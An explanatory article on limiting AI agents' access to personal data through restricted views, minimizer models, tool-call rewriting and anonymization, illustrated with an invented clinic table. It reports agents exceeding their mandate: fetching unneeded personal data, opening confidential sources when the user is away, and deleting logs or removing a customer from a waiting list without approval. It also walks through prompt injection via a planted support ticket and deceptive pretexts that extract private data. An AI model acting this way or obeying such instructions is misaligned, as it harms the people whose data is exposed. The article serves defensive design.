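# Giving AI Agents Minimized or Synthetic Data Instead of Raw Production Data

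## What can an AI agent be given instead of raw production data?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a database query, reads the result, and decides on the next call until the task is done. Companies and public bodies now let agents answer questions about their data, read error logs and repair software. Much of this work touches production data, the live records an organization's services run on, such as a shop's orders, a bank's accounts or a clinic's patient files. An agent with access to these records can send them to the wrong place or change them incorrectly.

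An organization can give an agent only the fields that the task needs, copies with some values hidden, statistics with a little random error added, artificial records, or just a description of the tables. Each of these is a reduced view, meaning anything an agent receives in place of the raw records. Statistical offices and software testers used such views long before agents existed. A programmer decides in advance which fields an ordinary program reads, but an agent gets a request in plain language and has to work out for itself which data the request calls for. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as one reason why data minimization, the principle of using only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, is harder with agents than with conventional software.

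### A clinic with a leap-year bug

A small invented example makes the choices concrete. A clinic keeps this table of patients:

| Name | Birth date | Postcode | Diagnosis | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 1994-07-11 | 40213 | diabetes | 555-0142 |
| Ben Okafor | 1991-12-03 | 40217 | asthma | 555-0178 |
| Clara Weiss | 1996-02-29 | 40219 | depression | 555-0119 |
| Daniel Lindqvist | 1968-05-23 | 40562 | hypertension | 555-0163 |
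| Emma Novak | 1963-09-30 | 40568 | depression | 555-0127 |
| Farid Haddad | 1965-01-17 | 40561 | hypertension | 555-0195 |

Every night a job goes down the table and texts a reminder to patients whose yearly check-up is near. The check-up falls on the patient's birthday, which the job calculates by replacing the birth year with the current year. Clara Weiss was born on 29 February, so in a non-leap year the job produces a date that does not exist and crashes at her row, and the three patients below her get no reminder.

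A name or phone number is a direct identifier, meaning it identifies a person by itself. Birth date and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination with other values. The diagnosis doesn't identify anyone in this table, but it is the fact patients would least want linked to their names.

### The path of one query

Suppose a developer tells an agent that last night's reminders did not go out, and asks it to find the cause and fix it. The agent reads the error log, finds that the run stopped on an invalid date, and queries the patient table. From there personal data can pass through eight places. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on privacy in agents, trace leaks along this whole path:

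1. The query. Its text can already hold personal data, as in a search for the row where the name is Clara Weiss.
2. The returned rows. A query for every column brings back diagnoses and phone numbers along with the birth dates.
3. The model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next step. The rows land here, next to the model's own reasoning, which can repeat any of them. If an outside company runs the model, the context travels to that company's servers.
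4. Tool arguments, the values an agent fills in when it calls another tool. The agent might open a ticket in the clinic's bug tracker with the title "Job fails for Clara Weiss, born 29 February 1996".
5. Memory, the notes an agent keeps for later sessions, which may serve a different user.
6. Messages to other agents, if the agent hands part of the job on.
7. Logs, in which the database, the tools and the agent software record what they handled.
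8. The answer that the developer reads.

For a chatbot without tools, an organization could prevent leaks by filtering the answer, but an agent can also expose data in tool calls and messages to other agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. Over 4,979 recorded runs in settings such as healthcare and finance, final answers in the study's multi-agent systems leaked data in 27.2% of cases and messages between agents in 68.8%. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and are now old. The study also counts any field the task did not require as a leak, even when it passes between two agents of the same organization, so the larger figure measures exposure, not harm. Still, an auditor who read only the answers would have missed most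 of the leaks. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary personal data in the arguments of nearly every tool call it examined.

The agent's loop can also expose more data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that turns employees' questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and runs them on the company's own data. When a result looks wrong, such as when a faulty join returns zero rows, the agent investigates and tries again, keeping the full context from step to step. It also offers to save corrections to a memory, either for one user or for everyone. These behaviors make the agent better at its work, but in the clinic they would add more patient rows to the context after each failed attempt, and perhaps a note about Clara Weiss to a memory that the whole staff shares.

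### How data leaks, and how it comes to harm

A leak happens when personal data reaches a person or system with no need or right to have it. Damage happens when an agent wrongly changes or deletes records. Either can come from error, excessive permissions, or an attack.

An agent with access to full records may take in more personal data than its task needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks using synthetic records, with no attacker involved. When a task concerned the fields of a record, the agent could request either a short list of fields or all of them, and the short list was always enough. The agents took in personal data beyond the task in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In the paper's opening example, a task needs one vital sign, but the agent also fetches the patient's national ID and home address. Agents that completed more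 tasks also tended to over-collect more. However, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of the tasks, while GPT-5.1 over-collected in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%, which suggests that a high completion rate doesn't require a high rate of over-collection. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) offered agents the same fact from three sources. For example, an agent booking a ride from the airport could learn the arrival terminal by asking the user, by reading a public flight-tracking page, or by opening the user's private travel account, which also holds passport details. Five models with downloadable weights opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average, and in 45% when the user was not there to ask.

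An agent can collect data it doesn't need without leaking it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea of how agents handle the data they collect. The test gave three agents 12 routine tasks. In one, a support agent had to use old tickets, some containing private access tokens, to brief an engineer without passing the tokens on. Between 15% and 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of scenarios and the test environment. A good safety record in one set of scenarios did not carry over to the other. One agent met every safety criterion in all 60 runs of six scenarios, but failed at least one criterion in 40% of its completed runs of the other six.

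Agents can also damage records by mistake. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports on an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to carry out its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

Excessive permissions let any such mistake do more damage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that has broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. OpenAI's in-house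 agent can query only the tables that the employee using it may already query. This common rule stops users from reaching data through the agent that they couldn't reach themselves, but it does little for the clinic if the developer's own account can read every patient's record.

Attacks usually use prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025). A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a conventional database can keep them strictly apart. David C therefore thinks this vulnerability may never be completely fixed, and advises builders to limit what a successful attack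 can reach.

In 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how this works on a database. Willison, a software developer who writes about such attacks, describes the demonstration, which used a connector from the database company Supabase. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions. Later a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest tickets, and the assistant reads them through a database account that bypasses the rules on who may see which rows. If the assistant follows those instructions, it copies private data into a text field that the attacker can read. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reportedly lost data this way. It also conceded that prompt injection remains the main concern even when the agent can only read, and that its own countermeasures, such as wrapping query results in warnings to the model,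 had reduced the risk without removing it. It advised, "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." The clinic is open to the same attack if patients register online, since anyone can type instructions into the name field.

### Five reduced views of one table

The table below shows what the agent would receive in the clinic under each kind of reduced view. For views that consist of records, it gives one row.

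| Reduced view | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Fewer fields | 1996-02-29 |
| Masked values | Patient C, 1996-xx-xx, 402xx, depression, xxx-xxxx |
| Noisy statistics | Patients with depression: 3 (the true count is 2) |
| Synthetic records | Lena Hofer, 1993-10-05, 40215, depression, 555-0188 (no such person exists) |
| Table description only | patients (name: text, birth_date: date, postcode: text, diagnosis: text, phone: text) |

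Which of these is enough depends on the task. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or only a risk score. An agent fixing the clinic's bug would need only the column of birth dates. The masked row in the table wouldn't help, because it hides the day and month that cause the crash, and neither would the synthetic row, because it has a date that doesn't trigger it. Lahjouji and Colaco describe this as a common weakness of such transformations, since one that is strong enough to protect people can also make the data useless for the task.

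That drawback is worth accepting because an agent cannot leak what it never received. If Clara Weiss's diagnosis never enters the context, it cannot turn up in a ticket, a log, a memory or an answer, even if the agent is careless or an attacker takes control of it. Instructions to the agent don't provide the same assurance. When Biéchy and colleagues told their agents to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source, use of the confidential source fell by about one percentage point. Labeling each source to show how intrusive it was roughly halved the original rate, but many needless intrusions remained.

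A reduced view lowers the risk of leaks only if it replaces the raw records. An agent that has a masked copy but also a working password for the live database can still read the raw records. A reduced view also doesn't prevent the agent from damaging the clinic's records, because that risk depends on the agent's write access.

### What an agent can still work out

Even when a view completely replaces the raw data, the agent still sees everything in the view and can infer facts that nobody meant to disclose. In one case that Zhang and colleagues tested, an agent retrieves a list of purchases it does not need and can infer from it that the customer is pregnant, although no field records the pregnancy.

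The clinic's table shows how this happens. Only one patient, Clara Weiss, was born on 29 February, so anyone who knows her birthday can find her in a list of bare birth dates and learn that she is a patient. Suppose the agent receives the birth dates on Monday to fix the bug, and a list of postcodes with diagnoses on Tuesday for a report on local health. Neither list contains names, but if both keep the same row order, the third row of each belongs to Clara, and the second list shows that she has depression. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, where several releases that each follow the rules together disclose something that none discloses alone. It is among the risks in their survey that the fewest protections address. Agents increase the risk because they make many requests and keep the results.

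Exact totals have the same weakness. If a count of patients with depression returns two, and the same count without anyone born on 29 February returns one, the difference reveals that Clara Weiss, the only patient with that birthday, has depression. Noisy statistics include random error to make this subtraction unreliable. Synthetic records can also carry traces of real people if the model that generated them learned from the real table.

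A table description contains no patient data, but it shows what an organization records about people. Some column names are unsurprising, such as "diagnosis" in a clinic's database, but an outsider could learn from "hiv_test_date" that the clinic records HIV test dates. Hiding the description from users may not keep it secret, since Lahjouji and Colaco cite attacks that reconstruct hidden table and column names with high accuracy by questioning the model that writes the queries.

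## How can an agent be limited to the data its task needs?

Limiting an agent to the data its task needs requires a decision about which data that is and a way to enforce it. The clinic's database administrator could decide in advance, with a rule that agents working on the reminder job may read only birth dates. A second model could decide at the start of each task. Or the agent could decide as it works, under an instruction to take no more than it needs. That instruction works only to the extent that the agent follows it, whereas the database would enforce the administrator's rule whatever the agent tried.

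Four designs take the decision away from the agent, each at a different point on the path of a query:

| Design | Who or what decides | Where the limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted database views | An administrator, in advance | In the database, before any rows come back |
| Separate minimizer | A second model, at the start of the task | Between the data store and the agent |
| Rewriting of tool calls | Rules about each tool's inputs, at every call | Between the agent and the tool |
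| Table description only | The software that writes the description | Between the data and the model |

### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest way to limit an agent's data use is to add a line to its prompt. Biéchy and colleagues tested how much written guidance changes an agent's choice of source when it can get the same fact from the user, a public page or a confidential account. They built 55 synthetic tasks in 11 categories of personal data and ran each of five models 3,300 times under each kind of guidance. Their rates cover only runs in which the agent obtained the fact and finished the task.

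The agents opened the confidential source in 30% of runs, and a privacy instruction alone barely changed that. Labeling each source's intrusiveness as minimal, low or extreme reduced the rate to 22.7%, and combining the labels with the instruction reduced it to 15%. For Google's Gemma 4, the instruction alone lowered the rate by 0.1 percentage points and the labels alone by 3.6 points, but the two together lowered it by 17 points. So it's worth labeling tools and telling the agent to heed the labels, although the agents still opened a confidential account for no reason in about one run in seven.

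Some of the apparent caution also depended on the user being able to reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b opened the confidential source in 10% of runs, largely because it usually asked the user instead. When the user could not reply, it opened the source in 42% of runs.

Instructions are somewhat more effective at limiting what agents pass on, but still not effective enough. *ToolMinimize* reports a test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday requests. With an ordinary prompt, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained personal data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions and examples, 36% to 76% still did. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs." These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

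### Views in the database

A view is a stored query that users read as if it were a table. For the reminder bug, the clinic's administrator could write:

```sql
CREATE VIEW reminder_debug AS
SELECT birth_date FROM patients;
```

The administrator then gives the agent's database account permission to read this view but no permission on the patients table. If the agent tries to read diagnoses, the database returns an error.

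A database can restrict rows as well as columns. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes row-level security, a feature of common database systems such as PostgreSQL and SQL Server. Users write their queries normally, and the database automatically adds a condition to each one. A sample policy in *The Queen's Guard* (2021) combines both kinds of limit on a table of customer accounts. It allows access only to rows from certain postcodes, depending on the network address of the request, and hides all but the last four digits of card numbers.

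A row rule can hide the data an agent needs for debugging. Suppose the clinic let the agent see only patients whose check-up falls this week. The database would have to calculate each patient's check-up date, and that calculation fails for Clara Weiss. If the rule left out patients whose date couldn't be calculated, it would hide the one row that explains the crash.

The same person may also need different data for different jobs, so some systems tie access to a purpose. The idea goes back to 2002, when *Hippocratic Databases*, by Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, argued that database systems should be responsible for the privacy of the data they manage. Their design attached purposes and consent to the data, and the database checked them at each access. According to eWeek's *IBM at Work on Hippocratic Database*, IBM built a prototype that compared a website's stated data practices with a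 user's preferences. The web standard for stating those practices could not enforce them.

In the clinic, access for the purpose "send reminders" would include birth dates and phone numbers, and access for "report on local health" would include postcodes and diagnoses. Writing a view of the data by hand for each purpose is slow. Lahjouji and Colaco describe Data Guard, a 2025 system for large data warehouses that generates masking views automatically and binds each access to its declared purpose.

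The clinic should fix the agent's purpose when the developer opens the task. If the agent picks its own purpose, an attacker who controls the agent can pick another one. The clinic also shouldn't rely on the model to apply the access rules when it writes a query. Lahjouji and Colaco cite tests in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions poorly.

Views require someone to foresee each task, so they suit recurring work, such as a nightly job or a monthly report, better than new requests. Rules also accumulate. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) gives an example in which 1,000 policies add as many as 3,000 conditions to a single query.

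### A second model that selects the fields

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for requests that no administrator has foreseen. In its setting, a personal assistant holds a user's profile and talks to outsiders, for example to book a restaurant table. The restaurant may ask for more personal data than the booking requires.

The design splits the work between two models. The user first states the task. A minimizer, which is a language model with its own prompt, then checks each field of the user's profile and outputs only those it classifies as appropriate to reveal for that task. A second model receives those fields and holds the conversation. In the paper's notation, the reply is A(q, t, M(t, U)), where A is the second model, q the outsider's question, t the task, M the minimizer and U the full profile. M does not take q as input, so the outsider's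 messages cannot change which fields it selects.

The researchers compared this design with a baseline agent that held the whole profile and was told to decide for itself what was appropriate to share. The experiment therefore directly compares withholding data with telling a model not to reveal it. They generated 20 synthetic user profiles with 26 fields each and wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. Some questions asked for a field directly, while others added a false pretext, such as an alien invasion that could be stopped only if the agent answered. The results below come from an easier subset with 20 fields and six tasks, and "private" means private for the given task.

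| Model | Private data withheld under attack, full profile | Private data withheld under attack, selected fields | Useful data shared without attack, full profile | Useful data shared without attack, selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

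When the outsider asked without deception, the instructed baseline withheld 89% to 96% of private data, nearly as much as the split design's 96% to 98%. But a single misleading question got the baseline to reveal more than half of the private data. The same question could also mislead the conversational model in the split design, but that model had little private data to reveal.

Minimization lost some useful information, because the minimizer sometimes removed a field the task needed. Gemini Ultra lost about ten percentage points this way, and GPT-4 lost less than one. Gemini Ultra also produced the reference labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably inflates its own scores.

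For the split design, the scores in the table also count any field that the minimizer removed as withheld, even if the agent then guessed the value. An agent can often work out a name from an email address, for example. When the agent had to answer questions in its own words, across the full set of fields and tasks, the split design refused 84% of attacks on private data, compared with 31% for the baseline.

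With a company database, this design requires trusting the minimizer instead of the agent, because the minimizer's second step reads the full profile. The clinic would have to run the minimizer on its own servers, or have it choose columns by name and let ordinary software retrieve the data.

### Rewriting what the agent sends out

A view or a minimizer limits what reaches the agent. *ToolMinimize* presents software that works at the other end, on the values an agent is about to send to a tool. It intercepts each call and handles it in four stages:

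1. Classify. Search patterns and lists of sensitive places find personal data in the call, including data that only hints at something private, such as the name of a cancer hospital.
2. Score. Each item gets a privacy cost, and the software adds the costs up.
3. Analyze. The tool's description of its inputs shows which fields the tool requires and, if the developer has annotated them, how precise they need to be.
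4. Rewrite. The software removes a value, makes it coarser, replaces it with a harmless stand-in, or cuts it short.

Each item of data that an agent sends to a tool gets a risk score of S × E × N. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data processing contract. N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. If an agent asks an outside weather service about "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center" and includes the street address and postcode, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. A rewritten call that asks only about New York scores zero.

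The main comparison used 60 scenarios with simulated tool calls. The average privacy penalty was 11.68 without protection, 6.71 with the best privacy prompt (whose effect was also simulated), and 4.29 with a conventional detector of personal data. Blocking every call that contained highly sensitive data lowered the penalty to 0.47, but left usable calls in only 3% of scenarios. Rewriting the calls lowered it to 0.59 and kept every call formally valid. On 307 real calls from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, rewriting reduced the penalty by 81% to 92%, depending on the model.

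A valid call can still fail to produce the needed result. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which the software had removed the addresses. The detector also misses some identifiers, which are then sent unchanged. In its default form it found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, and adding a name-recognition model raised this to 73.9%.

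The clinic could use such software on the agent's bug tickets. Ideally, it would remove Clara Weiss's name from the title "Job fails for Clara Weiss, born 29 February 1996." But if it also reduced the birth date to 1996, the developer would lose the clue to the bug. The agent would also still have her row in its context, so rewriting works best as a second layer behind a view.

### Sending a description and running the code elsewhere

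Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, describe a design in which the model gets a description of the data instead of the records, and writes a program that runs where the data is. The principle is older than language models. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English medical records, wrote their code against random dummy data. The platform then ran the code on the real records and released only checked results.

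The paper's main example is a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife:

1. Software on the user's machine describes the table. It lists each column's type, the range of each numeric column, the values of columns with few distinct entries, and three examples from other text columns. The description takes up 4 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth of the table.
2. The user asks which five species caused the most damage. The model receives the question and the description, and returns a short program.
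3. The program runs on the full table in an isolated part of the user's browser. The user sees that Canada geese come first, at $15.4 million, and the model doesn't see the result.
4. The user checks the program and keeps it. It can process next year's file without calling the model again.

For the reminder bug, the model could write a program that applies the job's date calculation to every birth date and collects the failures. The developer would run it on the clinic's server and find that the calculation fails for 29 February.

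In practice, though, a coding agent usually runs its code, reads the output and corrects its mistakes, and that output can bring data into the model's context. If the program crashes with the message "cannot create date 2026-02-29 for Clara Weiss," and the agent reads the message to diagnose the error, the model receives her name and birthday. The same happens when the agent prints a few rows to check the code.

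Pawlak and colleagues require the organization to choose how much of this feedback the model receives. The software can return nothing, only syntax errors (which contain no data), or logs and sample output after filtering or approval by the user. Their own implementation returns syntax errors automatically, and runtime logs only if the application passes them on. It does not yet remove sensitive values from those logs. With less feedback, the model is less able to correct its errors, and the user has to describe what went wrong.

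The description can also leak patient data. The researchers' software lists every value of a category column with up to 50 distinct entries. A table of six patients has at most six distinct entries per column, so a description made this way could include all the names and phone numbers. A description for the clinic should therefore give only column names and types, which would also keep out any instructions an attacker had typed into the name field. The generated program still needs a sandbox without open network access because it handles the real records.

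The evidence that models can work this way is promising but limited. The researchers tested three tasks on one table of disasters, with three runs each, and compared the output with known answers. Qwen3 8B, a small model running on a laptop, passed every run, as did one setting of Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed two of three runs on a task about totals and one of three on a task about trends. The researchers call these results only indicative. They didn't test the models with access to the data, so the results can't show how much the restriction reduces accuracy. They also didn't measure leaks. The design doesn't suit tasks that require reading the records themselves, such as summarizing doctors' notes.

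### When nobody knows at the start what the task needs

All four designs require at least a rough idea of which data a task needs, and a request in ordinary language often doesn't provide one. For example, "Last night's reminders did not go out" doesn't mention any data field, and the cause could be a malformed phone number, an expired account with the text message provider or a bad date. A minimizer that read only this sentence might well select the phone numbers, because texting requires them, and leave out the birth dates. Models are also poor at predicting the smallest set of data that a task needs.

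Bagdasarian and colleagues found that their minimizer withheld less private data when it received only a general area, such as recommendations, instead of a specific task, such as suggesting a film for tonight. The share withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. It fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for film suggestions but stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment.

People can disagree about what data is necessary even for a specific task. The same study labels a user's vacation preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview because the employer has to schedule shifts. Under data protection law, too, what is necessary depends on the purpose, so a vague purpose does little to limit the data.

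In debugging, the agent's data needs emerge during the work, even if the request is perfectly clear. The agent has to read the log before anyone can tell that birth dates matter. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists as an open problem of data minimization how to grant an agent minimal access, without burdening the user, when its exact needs are unknown at the start.

One way to limit the data is to start the agent with very little and let it ask for more. In the clinic, the agent could begin with the table description, the reminder job's code and an error log without names. The log contains an invalid-date error, so the agent asks how many birth dates the job fails to convert and learns that there is one. It then asks for the day and month of that date, and the answer, 29 February, is enough to explain the crash. The agent never needs the year of birth, the name or the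 diagnosis. It also gives a reason for each request, which the developer can check against the previous result. This is easier than judging at the start what the whole task will require.

Bagdasarian and colleagues include such a step in their design. If an outsider asks for a field that the minimizer held back, the system asks the user, who can approve that single field. This helps when a doctor has a legitimate question that the original task did not cover. But the experiments score single questions and answers, so they don't show how well people judge such requests over a long task. Lahjouji and Colaco knew of no deployed agent that lets the user of the data negotiate for more detail within a policy's limits.

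With stepwise access, every request interrupts someone, and people who face many requests may stop reading them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* points out that consent dialogs on websites have conditioned people to agree without thinking. Fixed rules could approve harmless requests, such as counts over the whole table, and leave only requests for individual values to a person. If nobody is there to answer, as when a job fails at night, the request should wait. The clinic can't count on the agent to hold back by itself, because the agents in the study by Biéchy and colleagues opened confidential sources much more often when the user was away.

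An attacker can also try to obtain data by using hidden instructions to make an agent request it and invent a plausible reason. Several requests that look harmless individually can reveal more when their results are combined, as with the clinic's two lists in the same row order, so whoever approves a request needs to see what the agent has already received.

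## How do masking and grouping protect records?

An agent limited to the fields it needs still receives the real values in them. For a report on local health, a clinic's agent might receive patients' birth dates, postcodes and diagnoses. The clinic can first change these values so that they reveal less about each patient. Most of the methods come from disclosure control, the statistical practice of releasing data while limiting what it reveals about individuals.

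### Ways to hide a value

| Method | Example from the clinic | What the agent can still use | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Leave Clara Weiss's diagnosis blank | All other values, unchanged | A gap can mark an unusual patient |
| Redaction | "Call [NAME] about her insulin" | The rest of the text | The words around the gap |
| Consistent tokens | Clara Weiss becomes P-7731 in every table | Joins between tables, counts per patient | Frequencies, links between tables |
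| Format-preserving replacement | 555-0119 becomes 555-0864 | Length and format | Any part that stays real, such as an area code |
| Generalization | 1996-02-29 becomes 1990s | True but coarser values, rough order | Whatever the members of a group have in common |
| Rounding | 1996-02-29 becomes 1996-03-01 | Approximate order and distribution | The approximate value |
| Top coding | Age 63 becomes "60 or over" | Exact values below the limit | That the patient is above the limit |
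| Swapping | Ana Ruiz and Clara Weiss exchange postcodes | Exact totals for each column | Real values, though some are in the wrong row |
| Noise | 1996-02-29 becomes 1996-03-09 | Averages over many patients | The approximate value |

Consistent tokens are useful when an agent works across several tables. Suppose the clinic also keeps a table of appointments. If the clinic replaces Clara Weiss's name with P-7731 in both tables, the agent can join them and count her visits without learning her name. When the clinic keeps a separate key for turning the tokens back into names, the method is called pseudonymization.

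But the tokens preserve the pattern of Clara's visits. A neighbor who sees her go to the clinic every Tuesday can look for the token with an appointment every Tuesday, then read her diagnosis in the patient table. New tokens for each task would at least keep an agent from using them to link data between tasks. The clinic also has to choose the tokens at random or compute them with a secret key. If it computed them from phone numbers with a public formula, anyone could apply that formula to all 10,000 numbers that begin with 555 and look for a match.

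Masked values need a realistic format because software often rejects values that look wrong. For example, the reminder job might reject the phone number xxx-xxxx but accept 555-0864. In Microsoft's example of a masked database, random characters replace last names and the name part of email addresses, while email endings and phone area codes stay real. Made-up phone numbers can belong to real people, so an agent that tests the reminder job on them could text a stranger.

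Generalization makes a record less specific but keeps it true, while swapping values between records or adding noise can make it false. Sweeney points out in *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression* that noise can preserve overall statistics while destroying the truth of individual records. An agent can still use noisy birth dates to calculate patients' average age, but it would give a wrong answer if asked for one patient's birth date.

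### Grouping records until nobody stands out

Removing the names and phone numbers doesn't make the clinic's table anonymous, because each patient has a different birth date and postcode. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a test for whether a table hides people well enough among others. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it, such as a birth date and postcode, appears in at least k rows.

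To make its six rows 3-anonymous, the clinic first deletes the names and phone numbers. Reducing the birth dates to years doesn't help, because all six years differ, but reducing them to decades produces two groups of three. The postcodes in each group differ only in the last digit, so the clinic removes that digit:

| Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 4021* | diabetes |
| 1990s | 4021* | asthma |
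| 1990s | 4021* | depression |
| 1960s | 4056* | hypertension |
| 1960s | 4056* | depression |
| 1960s | 4056* | hypertension |

Someone who knows Clara Weiss's birth date and postcode now finds three rows that fit her and has a one in three chance of picking the right one. The records also lose detail, including the date that crashes the reminder job.

The protection also depends on a correct list of quasi-identifiers. Sweeney assumes that the data holder can tell which columns also appear in outside sources, and concedes that a mistake leaves people easier to identify. Identifying those columns is harder with an agent, because the outside sources include everything else it can read, such as its memory, a shared mailbox or the web.

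### When a group shares a diagnosis

If Emma Novak had hypertension instead of depression, the table would still be 3-anonymous, but all three patients in the 1960s group would have hypertension. A neighbor who knows that Daniel Lindqvist is a patient, and roughly how old he is and where he lives, would learn his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) calls this attribute disclosure and distinguishes it from identity disclosure, in which someone links a person to a particular record. k-anonymity protects only against identity disclosure.

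Groups whose members all have the same diagnosis turn up by chance even in large tables. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives an estimate for a table of 60,000 people with three possible diagnoses unrelated to age or address. If the data holder sorts them into 12,000 groups of five, about 148 groups will contain only one diagnosis, which exposes the diagnoses of about 740 people.

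Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive column. Researchers have made that phrase precise in several ways:

- Distinct ℓ-diversity requires at least ℓ different values in each group.
- Entropy ℓ-diversity requires −Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ in each group, where p is the share of the group that has a given value. The sum is largest when all values are equally common.
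- Recursive (c, ℓ)-diversity requires r₁ < c(r_ℓ + … + r_m), where r₁ is the count of the most common value in the group, r₂ that of the next most common, and so on down to r_m. It keeps the most common value from dominating.

In the altered table, the clinic could reach distinct 2-diversity by merging the two groups into one that covers births from 1960 to 1999 and postcodes beginning with 40. The neighbor would then find four possible diagnoses for Daniel. But the agent could no longer compare older patients with younger ones.

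The original table, in which Emma has depression, already has distinct 2-diversity. It does not have entropy 2-diversity, because two of the three patients in the 1960s group have hypertension. That group's entropy is 0.64, below the required log 2, or 0.69. A neighbor who guessed that Daniel has hypertension would be right two times out of three. If the neighbor also knew that Daniel does not have depression, hypertension would be the only possibility left. Machanavajjhala and colleagues show that an attacker generally needs ℓ − 1 such facts to rule out all the other values, so a higher ℓ gives more protection even if the clinic doesn't know what the neighbor knows.

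Li and colleagues object that counting different values ignores what the values mean. In one of their examples, 1% of 10,000 virus tests are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as two values allow, yet everyone in it appears to have a 50% chance of being infected. Another group contains three different diagnoses, gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, but still reveals that every member has a stomach disease.

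Under t-closeness, the distribution of the sensitive column in each group must be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. The distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. If f_ij is the share moved from value i to value j, and d_ij is how far apart the two values are, the work is Σ d_ij f_ij. Moving a share from gastritis to gastric ulcer can therefore take less work than moving the same share from gastritis to flu.

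For the clinic, suppose any two different diagnoses are a distance of 1 apart. In the whole table, a sixth of patients have diabetes, a sixth asthma, a third depression and a third hypertension. In the 1990s group, a third have diabetes, a third asthma and a third depression. To match the whole table, a sixth of the group would have to move from diabetes to hypertension and another sixth from asthma, so the distance is 1/3. The 1960s group is also 1/3 away. The table therefore satisfies t-closeness for t = 1/3 but not for t = 0.2.

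A small t limits what anyone can learn about how diagnoses vary with age and place. Li and colleagues accept this because a clear picture of that relationship exposes individuals. But an agent writing a report on local health has to describe that relationship, so the clinic must choose how much of it to give up.

### Two safe extracts that disclose a diagnosis together

All these tests apply to one table at a time, but an agent that gets a new extract for each task can compare the extracts. Suppose the clinic gives its agent the 3-anonymous table above for the health report, and later asks it to plan which specialists the clinic will need in each half of the year. Check-ups fall on patients' birthdays, so the clinic provides each patient's diagnosis and the half of the year their birthday falls in. It leaves out birth decades and postcodes, and shuffles the rows.

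| Extract | Group | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Health report | Born in the 1990s, postcode 4021* | asthma, depression, diabetes |
| Health report | Born in the 1960s, postcode 4056* | depression, hypertension, hypertension |
| Staffing plan | Birthday from January to June | depression, hypertension, hypertension |
| Staffing plan | Birthday from July to December | asthma, depression, diabetes |

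Each extract is 3-anonymous, and every group contains at least two different diagnoses. But Clara Weiss was born in February 1996, so she belongs to the 1990s group in the health extract and the January to June group in the staffing extract. Depression is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. The same comparison reveals the diagnosis of Emma Novak, who was born in September 1963.

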